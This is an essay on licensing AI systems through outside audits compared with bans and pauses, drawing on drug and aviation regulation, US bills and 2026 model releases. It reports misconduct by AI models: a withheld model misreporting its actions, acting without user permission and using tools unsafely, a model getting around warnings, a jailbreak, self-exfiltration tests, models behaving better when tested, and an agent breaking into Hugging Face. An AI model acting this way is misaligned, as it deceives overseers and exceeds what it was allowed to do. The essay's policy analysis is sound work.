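# Licensing AI systems by audit instead of banning them

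## What is the difference between a ban, a licence and an audit?

Under artificial intelligence (AI) licensing, nobody may build, release or use certain AI systems without official permission. The United States already requires such permission for new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear power plants. Some supporters of AI licensing want permission to depend on an audit, an examination of the system by someone other than its developer. Some critics would prohibit the most dangerous systems whatever an auditor found, while others would let developers release their systems first and hold them responsible for any harm afterwards.

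### The terms

A blanket ban prohibits a whole class of systems, whatever the evidence about any one of them. For example, *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) mentions that California, Hawaii and Massachusetts ban the use of credit scores in car insurance. An insurer there can't use them even if it proves that its own scoring is accurate. A pause, or moratorium, is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A rule against training any larger model for the next six months would be a pause.

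A licence is official permission that a developer needs to build or release a system, or that a customer needs to use it. The authority that grants it can attach conditions and can withdraw it. The certificate that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues for each type of aircraft is a licence in this sense. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing AI models on the FAA's pattern, calls this arrangement "approval regulation". Under it, a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

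An audit is an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether a system or the company behind it meets a stated standard. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) gives the example of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS and reported racial bias against defendants of colour, but it had no power to remove the software from the courts. An audit's findings are binding only if a law, contract or licence makes them so. Companies also call reviews by their own staff "internal audits", but Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders do not regard these as independent, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

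An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described one in which testers check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). An auditor may rely on such evaluations, as well as on training data, technical documents, system logs and interviews with staff.

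A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024 *Certified Safe* listed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples. Newer models have since overtaken all three, and a law that named particular models would have become outdated just as fast. Legislators therefore tend to use a compute threshold, which applies a rule to every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations. Altman told the senators that a compute threshold was the easiest way to decide which models to cover, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He would have preferred a threshold based on capability, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. He thought this kind of threshold would be more accurate but harder to write.

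### Who has to prove what

The regimes differ in what the law permits before anyone has proved anything, and in who must provide the proof. The most lenient rules only require disclosure. For example, a law might require employers to tell applicants that they screen candidates with AI. The screening stays lawful until a regulator or a rejected applicant shows that it does harm.

| Regime | Default | Who carries the burden of proof | What evidence can change |
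|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Lawful | The regulator or the injured person | Proof of harm can stop the system or bring a penalty |
| Licence | Unlawful | The developer | Proof that one system is safe enough lifts the prohibition for that system; later proof of danger restores it |
| Pause | Unlawful for now | Whoever wants it to end, unless it simply expires | Proof that the condition holds ends the pause for everyone |
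| Blanket ban | Unlawful | Nobody, since no showing about a system counts | Nothing for a single system; only a change in the law helps |

*Certified Safe* recounts how American drug law, after a disaster, moved from allowing new drugs by default to forbidding them by default. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested for toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. An Act of 1938 then required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to refuse, however, and if it did not, the firm could start selling. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required trials of whether a drug was effective. A default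 can evidently shift gradually, and much depends on what the law allows before the regulator has decided.

Malgieri and Pasquale want AI to be licensed. They say a licence "flips the presumption", so that a product or activity is unlawful until the entity that wants to develop, sell or use it has proven otherwise. They argue that developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and usually have more money and staff. Lawsuits take years, and a company that expects small fines can treat them as a cost of doing business. An order to stop may also do harm if it comes late. When the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023, many users who had grown attached to it suffered distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, and take the episode as a reason to check such a product before people come to depend on it.

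On this view, the developer must justify the system. Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish a justification from an explanation, which describes how a system reached its result. To justify a system, the developer must prove that it complies with a norm from outside the system. A lender might explain exactly how its software scores applicants and still fail to justify the scoring, if the software discriminates. Malgieri and Pasquale would require each developer seeking a licence to submit a statement showing that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would assess the statement before the system went on sale, and the public could read it or at least a summary. They call the European Union's draft AI Act, as it stood when they wrote, a "timid" version of the same idea, in part because it kept the technical documentation confidential.

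Malgieri and Pasquale are unclear about which AI systems their proposal covers. In one passage the duty applies to all AI systems before sale, in another only to high-risk ones, and they also suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices. The scope matters for estimating the cost, because licensing a few dozen powerful models is a very different undertaking from licensing every hiring tool. They are clearer about what happens after approval. Because a company may win a licence by promising good conduct and then break that promise, they would keep inspections, lawsuits and renewals, much as authorities retest the eyesight of older drivers.

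Under licensing, a system is therefore banned until the authority approves it. Supporters of licensing and supporters of a blanket ban can agree about nearly everything that should be unlawful on a given day, but they disagree about whether evidence about one system may lift the prohibition for that system. Some ethicists, for example, want facial recognition banned. Malgieri and Pasquale would license a specialised database of terrorists' faces but refuse the same technology to an agency that wanted to ticket speeding drivers or search for benefits fraud.

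A policy's label doesn't always match its effect. A licensing authority whose standard no developer can meet has imposed a ban in practice, and one that approves every application has added only paperwork to the disclosure rules. A pause can also turn into a licence if the condition for ending it is that each developer prove its own system safe, because evidence about individual systems then matters again. If the pause instead ends only after a general advance in safety research, a careful developer has to wait as long as a careless one.

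### Company, model or use

An authority can license a company, a model or a particular use, and each choice calls for different evidence. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) distinguishes technology audits, which examine a system's properties and capabilities, from process audits, which examine how a company governs itself and manages quality. A process audit suits a company licence because it can check whether the firm finds its own mistakes and whether its safety staff can stop a project. A model licence requires tests of the model itself. Mökander thinks good auditing has to combine the two types. The history of safety engineering supports him, since most accidents in that field come from flawed requirements or mishandling and comparatively few from a broken component.

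Licensing the use means considering the setting. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research on people who had searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease. Software found tiny tremors in their mouse movements that no human observer could have detected. A health service might receive a licence to draw that inference because it could offer early diagnosis and support, but a firm that meant to discriminate against the people it identified would not.

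At the 2023 Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for rules of this kind, applied at the point where the technology meets society. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that they would suffice for general-purpose models, because the same tool that writes a joke can also help with election fraud. Her objection is strong against licensing uses alone, since the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, and some of the worst would come from people who never apply for a licence. It is much weaker for software built for one task, such as scoring job applicants, where the use is known and the harm depends mostly on the setting.

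### Training, internal deployment and release

A regulator must separately decide whether to step in before a company trains a model, before the company starts using it internally, or before the public gets access. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside Altman, asked for control at the last of these stages, through a safety review like the FDA's before "widespread deployment". Malgieri and Pasquale likewise place their check before a system goes on sale.

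Neither version clearly covers internal deployment, in which a developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it or without ever releasing it. A company could train a powerful model and use it for its own software and research without ever offering it to a customer. *Certified Safe* lists five major obstacles to a licensing scheme, and the first is unsanctioned deployment, with internal use as the example. Its plan therefore requires a developer that intends to exceed the compute threshold to get permission before training the model and further approval before deploying it. Requiring permission this early is also meant to protect the model from theft during development.

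Before training, a developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use but can only estimate what the finished model will be able to do. The compute threshold, though crude, therefore suits this first gate, whereas the capability thresholds that Altman preferred can be used only once there is a model to test. *Certified Safe* also concedes that computation may prove a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

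### How licensing entered the debate

The idea of licensing AI predates today's popular chatbots. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a 2017 law review article by Andrew Tutt, "An FDA for Algorithms", and a German government commission that recommended licensing procedures for high-risk algorithmic systems in 2019. The idea reached a wide audience on 16 May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee what he would do if he could write the rules. He proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, a set of tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. He said the scheme was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for the models of that day. Senator Lindsey Graham compared it to the licensing of nuclear plants. Montgomery resisted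 a new agency, though she accepted that some AI tools might need a licence.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. The first of its five pillars, as listed by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. According to the wording reproduced in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), companies would need a licence to develop either sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The licence would thus have gone to a company for a model, sometimes because of the model's use. The framework did not become law. Federal policy moved in the opposite direction in January 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that,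 as Verma and colleagues report, revoked AI policies seen as barriers to American innovation. Licensing returned in 2026 in proposals that tie a model's release to an outside audit. These proposals now compete with a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities.

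## Why allow the systems that an audit would clear?

People who prefer licensing to a ban usually start from the fact that a ban covers harmless systems along with dangerous ones. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. A class of AI systems, such as frontier models, contains some systems that are safe enough to use and some that are not.
2. The safe systems have value, and people lose that value if the law forbids them.
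3. An audit can tell the safe systems from the unsafe ones well enough, at a reasonable cost.
4. The law should not take away something valuable when a narrower rule would give enough protection.

If all four are true, banning the whole class needlessly gives up the value of its safe systems, and licensing is the better rule.

This argument depends mostly on the claim that audits can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. Someone might deny that the class contains any safe systems. Many who want to ban superintelligence, for example, think that nobody yet knows how to build a safe one. If they are right, a perfect audit would refuse every superintelligent system, and a licence would forbid exactly what a ban forbids. The two policies would differ only when an auditor mistakenly approved an unsafe system, so this disagreement is also about how accurate audits are. Accuracy also affects whether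 a licence gives "enough protection", which depends on how many unsafe systems are approved and how much damage each one does.

### Refusing one model

OpenAI recently withheld one of its own models while releasing another. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, republished as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission,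 and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

A day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own safety tests, the new model failed 4.3% of the time on a stress test of computer use, down from 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of another set of tests, down from 64.4%. GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, did better than either Sol model, at 2.4% on the stress test and 17.4% on the other set.

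OpenAI withheld only GPT-6.1 Astra, so its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. A ban on frontier models would have removed those two models as well. Withholding a single model deprives the public only of what it would have added to the models already available, which in this case was probably modest.

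The episode is weak evidence for licensing, though. The tests were internal, and OpenAI decided what counted as passing. The two models' results evidently differed enough to change a release decision, but an outsider can't tell whether the tests were accurate. Sol may have faults that the tests missed, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been safe enough for some restricted uses. Sol's figures also show that it improved on an older model, but not that it met a fixed standard. A licensing authority would have to say in advance whether a model that tries to get around warnings in 23.5% of tests is acceptable.

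### What "safe if audited" can mean

Supporters of licensing sometimes mean that a system is already safe and the audit shows this. Such an audit provides information about the system but doesn't change it. The tests must be accurate, and the developer must release the same system that the auditor examined. If the developer later retrains the model, or connects it to a payment system that the auditor never considered, the finding no longer applies. A system that fails stays forbidden, so this kind of audit makes nobody safer than a ban would.

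Others argue that an audit makes systems safer, because a developer that fails must repair its system to get a licence. For this to work, the auditor must report faults precisely enough for engineers to fix them, and the authority must be able to withhold the licence until they do. The auditor also needs new tests for the repaired system, since a developer that has seen the old ones could train the model to pass them without fixing the fault. Repairs can also make a system less useful. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", in which it gives up as soon as a task becomes difficult.

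OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the model came out nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 could be a repaired version of GPT-6.1, but it may be a new model, since OpenAI said in September that it would concentrate on making future models safer.

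A system may also need continued checking to stay safe. In June 2026 the US government issued an order that in effect suspended worldwide access to Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's guardrails, and told officials. Sexton (2026) recounts the episode in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. A jailbreak can make an unchanged model more dangerous because people have learned a new way to misuse it. Sexton, who writes that "deeming a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact," therefore wants evaluations to continue after release and decisions to be time-limited and, as far as possible, reversible.

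Continued checking requires incident reports, staff to investigate them, and an authority that can suspend the system quickly. It also requires a system that someone can withdraw. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so a licence that depends on continued checks makes little sense for a downloadable model. Its developer would have to show before release that the model would stay safe without those checks.

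Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Even if audits reliably lead developers to fix faults, an auditor might still be unable to tell when a system has no serious faults left, and a licensing authority has to make that judgment when it approves a release.

### How accurate the audit must be

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the audit's accuracy. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for frontier models. Suppose developers want to release 2,000 systems, of which 5% are unsafe. Each safe system benefits society by 10 units, and each unsafe one harms it by 1,000. An audit costs 1 unit. It catches 95% of the unsafe systems but also rejects 20% of the safe ones.

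There are then 100 unsafe systems and 1,900 safe ones. The auditors refuse 95 of the unsafe systems and 380 of the safe ones. They clear 1,520 safe systems, worth 15,200 units, and 5 unsafe ones, which do 5,000 units of harm. The audits cost 2,000 units. Licensing therefore yields a net 8,200 units, or 4.1 per system, while a ban yields nothing. If developers released everything without an audit, society would lose 81,000 units, or 40.5 per system.

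To try other numbers, let p be the chance that a system is unsafe, B the benefit of a safe system and L the loss from an unsafe one. Let s be the share of unsafe systems that the audit catches, f the share of safe systems that it refuses, and c its cost. The expected value of licensing, per system, is:

(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − s)L − c

The opening term is the benefit from safe systems that pass. The formula then subtracts the expected loss from unsafe systems that also pass, and the cost of the audit. Licensing beats a ban when the result is above zero, which happens when:

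s > 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − f)B − c] / (pL)

With the numbers above, the audit must catch more than about 87% of unsafe systems. If an unsafe system would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the audit must catch about 98.7%. An audit that catches 95% is therefore good enough when the loss is 1,000 but falls far short when it is 10,000. The table changes only this loss and keeps the audit the same.

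| Loss from one unsafe system | Release without an audit | Licence | Ban | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +8.5 | +6.6 | 0 | Release without an audit |
| 1,000 | −40.5 | +4.1 | 0 | Licence |
| 10,000 | −490.5 | −18.4 | 0 | Ban |

On these assumptions, unaudited release is best when the loss is below about 61 units, a ban is best when it is above 2,640, and licensing is best in between. People who agree about how accurate audits are can therefore still disagree about licensing if they expect different losses. If the possible loss has no limit, as some supporters of a ban believe, no audit that ever misses an unsafe system is accurate enough to justify licensing.

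The choice between an audit and a ban also depends on the share of systems that are unsafe. With a loss of 1,000, a ban is better once that share exceeds about 12%. An audit that suits mostly harmless software could therefore be a poor way to regulate a class in which one system in five is dangerous.

It would be hard to show that an audit is accurate enough. One method is to give auditors systems that are known to be unsafe and count how many they catch. To show with 95% confidence that an audit catches more than 87% of such systems, the auditors would have to catch 22 out of 22. To show with the same confidence that it catches more than 98.7%, they would have to catch about 230 without a miss. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence if the test systems were easier to catch than real ones, and a real model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

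An authority can usually catch more unsafe systems by raising its standard, but it will then refuse more safe ones too. Suppose the loss is 10,000 and a stricter audit catches 99% of the unsafe systems but refuses half of the safe ones. Licensing then yields −1.25 per system, which is still less than a ban yields. If the standard is so strict that nothing passes, licensing yields one unit per system less than a ban, because the authority still pays for the audits.

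Repeat applications cause a related problem. Suppose that in the original example all 475 refused developers apply again without having changed anything, and that the new audit is just as accurate but makes its errors independently. It clears another 304 safe systems, worth 3,040 units, and on average 4.75 unsafe ones, which cause losses of 4,750. The extra audits cost 475. The total falls from 8,200 units to 6,015, and nearly twice as many unsafe systems are in use. An authority that allows repeat applications should therefore ask what the developer has changed and keep the evidence from the failed audit.

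The calculation favours a ban by assuming that everyone obeys it. If a ban drove some developers to work in secret, with no outside checks, it would yield less than zero. The calculation also counts gains and losses to society, while a developer counts only its own. Suppose that a company collects the full benefit of 10 from a safe system but would have to pay for only 50 of the 1,000 units of damage from an unsafe one. It would expect to gain 7 units by releasing a system without an audit, although society would expect to lose 40.5. This is a strong reason why someone other than the developer should decide, whether under a licence or a ban.

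### Aircraft, medicines and frontier models

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants the most capable models to undergo technical testing and auditing, as aircraft do, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.

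The comparison with aviation works only while society can survive the worst accidents and learn from them. An aircraft crash kills a limited number of people, and investigators can then correct the design. Amodei accepts that the comparison may stop holding, perhaps relatively soon. He writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need more aggressive rules than he proposes. In the calculation above, this would raise L, and therefore the accuracy that an audit needs before licensing makes sense.

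Amodei used to argue only for disclosure because, he explains, nobody in 2023 and 2024 could say which tests would matter, so a law would probably have demanded the wrong ones. He says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant ones are very likely to take up 95% of its compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are left off the list. He now believes the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and his main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities posed real dangers to cybersecurity. But he says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come not long after. By his own reasoning, the case for mandatory testing is strongest for cyberattacks and weaker for loss of control, where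 auditors have less experience of what to look for.

In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. He fears that approval agencies will hold back drugs developed with the help of AI. A frontier model delayed by that many years would be obsolete before anyone could use it, so licensing models the way regulators approve drugs could in effect ban them.

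Amodei runs Anthropic, which his proposed rules would cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic published a regulatory framework for frontier AI alongside the essay and is prepared to back it with significant funding. The rules could block Anthropic's own models, or help the company by imposing costs that smaller competitors can't afford. His argument could still be right, but his interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of the claims that outsiders find hardest to check, such as whether testers can measure the risk of losing control of a model.

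Sexton, who doesn't sell AI models, argues mainly from fairness. He points out that the US government already blocks models, but without a settled procedure. The order against Fable 5 didn't follow a systematic evaluation, and nobody had determined that the model was more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, he says, but met a very different response. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made Fable 5 safe. Sexton would replace such decisions with mandatory vetting that stops unsafe models and lets safer ones through. He would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the general public. A licence could then preserve part of the value of a model too dangerous for general release.

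He concedes that a government agency may take years to make decisions that developers need within months, and that a future White House could abuse the power to refuse licenses. His memo makes a good case for basing decisions on evidence and a known procedure. It gives less reason to think that the evidence will be accurate, and even a fair procedure would clear dangerous models if it relied on poor tests.

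### Can a licence become as strict as a pause?

Some supporters of mandatory audits think that those who want a pause should accept licensing as well. They would require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and would raise the standard as models became more capable. If developers could no longer meet the standard, releases would stop, much as they would under a pause. Once a developer could meet it, it could release its system without a change in the law. Meanwhile, the licensing authority would have trained the inspectors and built the expertise needed to enforce a pause.

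These supporters also argue that a licence gives developers a reason to pay for safety research, since they can reach the market only with better evidence. Regulators began to set standards for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power before the relevant safety science was mature, and the standards led companies to develop it. A pause gives developers less incentive, particularly if it ends on a fixed date regardless of what they have learned. The argument is weaker against a pause that ends only when safety research reaches a stated goal, although even then each company might leave the research to others.

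Supporters of licensing also argue that a company that suspects its own model is dangerous may release it anyway, because holding back would lose customers to a rival. A standard that binds every company removes that pressure. A company can sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and released Sol the next day. The decision would have been much harder if a rival had been far ahead and OpenAI had had nothing else to offer.

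The claim that licensing can become as strict as a pause has two weaknesses. A licence that controls only release comes too late for a model that could do serious harm during training or inside the company. An authority also has to know when its standard is too low, and the audit may not reveal this. If officials believed their audit caught 95% of unsafe systems when it really caught 60%, then with the original numbers they would expect a gain of 4.1 units per system while society was losing 13.4. They would have no reason to tighten the standard until the harm became visible.

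## How would an audit decide whether a system is released?

Suppose a company that earns and spends tens of billions of dollars a year wants to train a new general-purpose model with 4 × 10^26 operations. The finished model is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in the software that regional hospitals use. Auditors estimate that a criminal gang with access to it could cause about $900 million of damage and seriously injure around 30 patients in one attack.

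A licensing regime needs rules for the hospital model at each stage, from the training plan to any order withdrawing it from the market. Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed several such regimes for the United States. None was law in December 2026, and they would lead to very different decisions about the model.

### Which models need an audit

Most of the proposals, including *Certified Safe*, use a compute threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total.

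Some proposals add a financial test to spare small companies, which makes sense only while dangerous models are expensive to build. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which accompanied Amodei's June essay, sets a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. To be covered, a developer would also need annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

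A badly chosen rule for which systems are covered can exempt the models that most need checking. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model would have earned nothing in the previous year, so it would be exempt at first, however dangerous it was.

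Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act uses capability instead. It covers any model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026). This definition would cover the hospital model even if a small firm had trained it cheaply. But, like the threshold Altman preferred, it works only once there is a model to test, and at first only the developer can test it. A law could avoid this problem by using computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide how strict the rest of the process should be.

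Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic expects that training a dangerous model may take less computation over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. If developers can one day train a dangerous model with only 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### What the developer has to prove

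Under *Certified Safe*, the company would need a "Training Authorization" before it started training a model. It would submit details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's abilities would grow. The regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the regulator would check the results against the list.

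The hospital model might be required to give criminals no significant help in attacking hospitals. The company's safety case could make three claims: the model refuses such requests, users can't get around the refusals, and staff would quickly notice and cut off anyone who did. Each claim needs its own evidence. If testers get around the refusals in an afternoon, the whole case depends on how quickly the staff react.

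A developer that chooses the audit's requirements can omit the danger it is least able to rule out, while a regulator may miss a danger it has never seen. *Certified Safe* names the difficulty of writing a specific and complete list of requirements as one of the main obstacles to its own plan. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers set their own risk thresholds within minimum rules from the Commerce Department, and an outside verifier judges whether their precautions are adequate.

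The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it would have to estimate the benefits as well as the risk. It could accept more risk from a model expected to speed up medical research than from one that wrote advertisements. This standard resembles the calculation in the previous section, but the bill gives no figures for the value of a benefit or the harm of a disaster, so two competent verifiers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model passes.

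### Who examines the model

Warner would send models to the National Security Agency. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would have the Department of Energy test them and would fine companies at least $1 million a day for not complying, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill in September 2026. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute in those talks over who should run the safety tests.

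Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to hire one, and the verifier would report to the department and the developer at least every six months. This resembles the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. There, the government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.

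Private regulators could also compete by being lenient. To discourage this, the government can take away the licence of any that miss their targets. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This kind of rule should work well against frequent, measurable harms such as fraud. It is much weaker against catastrophes, because a lenient verifier could keep a clean record for years before a disaster exposed its mistakes.

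Good auditors are also scarce. Anthropic concedes that a mature industry of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements of the federal framework OpenAI published in June depend on evaluation methods nobody has developed yet.

Under *Certified Safe*, a shortage of auditors or tests would keep models off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a shortage would let developers release models without hiring a verifier, because the duty to hire one begins up to a year after the department licenses a verifier that can take on clients. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin, though developers would still face the bill's simpler annual audit, which checks whether they follow their own published rules.

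### Who may refuse

Under a true licence, the authority can stop a model by withholding approval. *Certified Safe* works this way, and so does the National AI Charter Act, a plan that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would also have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.

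The other proposals mostly let a developer release its model unless someone intervenes. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's framework. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would be voluntary at first, so a company could ignore an unfavourable result. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model.

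Under options that Anthropic's June framework offers lawmakers, a government agency could act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave it too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might then fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, so that officials couldn't invent a danger to punish a company they disliked. But the agency then couldn't act if a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly called the hospital model safe, even if officials knew the evaluator was wrong.

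Another option in the framework would make the agency go to court, and Anthropic chose it for the draft bill it later sent to members of Congress. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed in October that it was circulating the draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth risk in the June framework, would not be grounds for halting a model.

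Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that under the draft bill, the department could not suspend a model by itself, even after deciding that the risk was imminent. A judge is a useful check on an arbitrary government, and a company might want one after the June order against Fable 5, which followed no settled procedure. But the judge would have to weigh disputed technical evidence while people continued to use the model. The June framework suggested temporary emergency orders that would end unless a court upheld them.

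These rules matter most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose one laboratory gets the hospital model to produce a working attack and another fails to. Under the licence proposed in *Certified Safe*, the company must resolve the disagreement before it can sell the model. Under either bill, the model could stay on sale because the government must make the case against it. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports a suspension, and Anthropic's draft requires the department to persuade a judge.

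### What happens if the deadline passes

Early American drug law allowed a firm to start selling if the regulator missed its deadline. Warner's bill would give the government even less control over timing. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) says that developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release or be fined at least $100,000 a day. Three weeks of testing would warn the government about the hospital model, but the fines only enforce the handover, so the government would have no obvious way to stop the release.

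The example from the previous section shows how much harm missed deadlines can do. An audited system in that example was worth 4.1 units on average, and an unaudited release was a loss to society of 40.5. Suppose the authority finishes only 70% of its audits on time, and unfinished audits cost nothing. If the law treats silence as approval, the average is a loss of about 9.3 units per system. Under that rule, licensing is worse than a ban once auditors miss the deadline for more than about 9% of systems. If the law treats silence as refusal, the average is still a gain of about 2.9 units.

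Refusal by default also has a drawback, because a short-staffed authority could ban safe models simply by being slow. A law could reduce that risk by allowing temporary, restricted licences. If the audit of the hospital model ran late, for example, the company might offer the model to a few vetted customers, with its hacking abilities switched off, until the authority decided.

### Use inside the company

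The FRONTIER Act also covers a developer's internal use of its models. Verifiers must examine the risks of internal use, large developers must normally send the government a summary of those risks every three months, and the Secretary can suspend internal use as well as public release. Unlike *Certified Safe*, the bill requires no permission in advance.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover incidents that begin before a model is released. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

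### Conditions, monitoring and new audits

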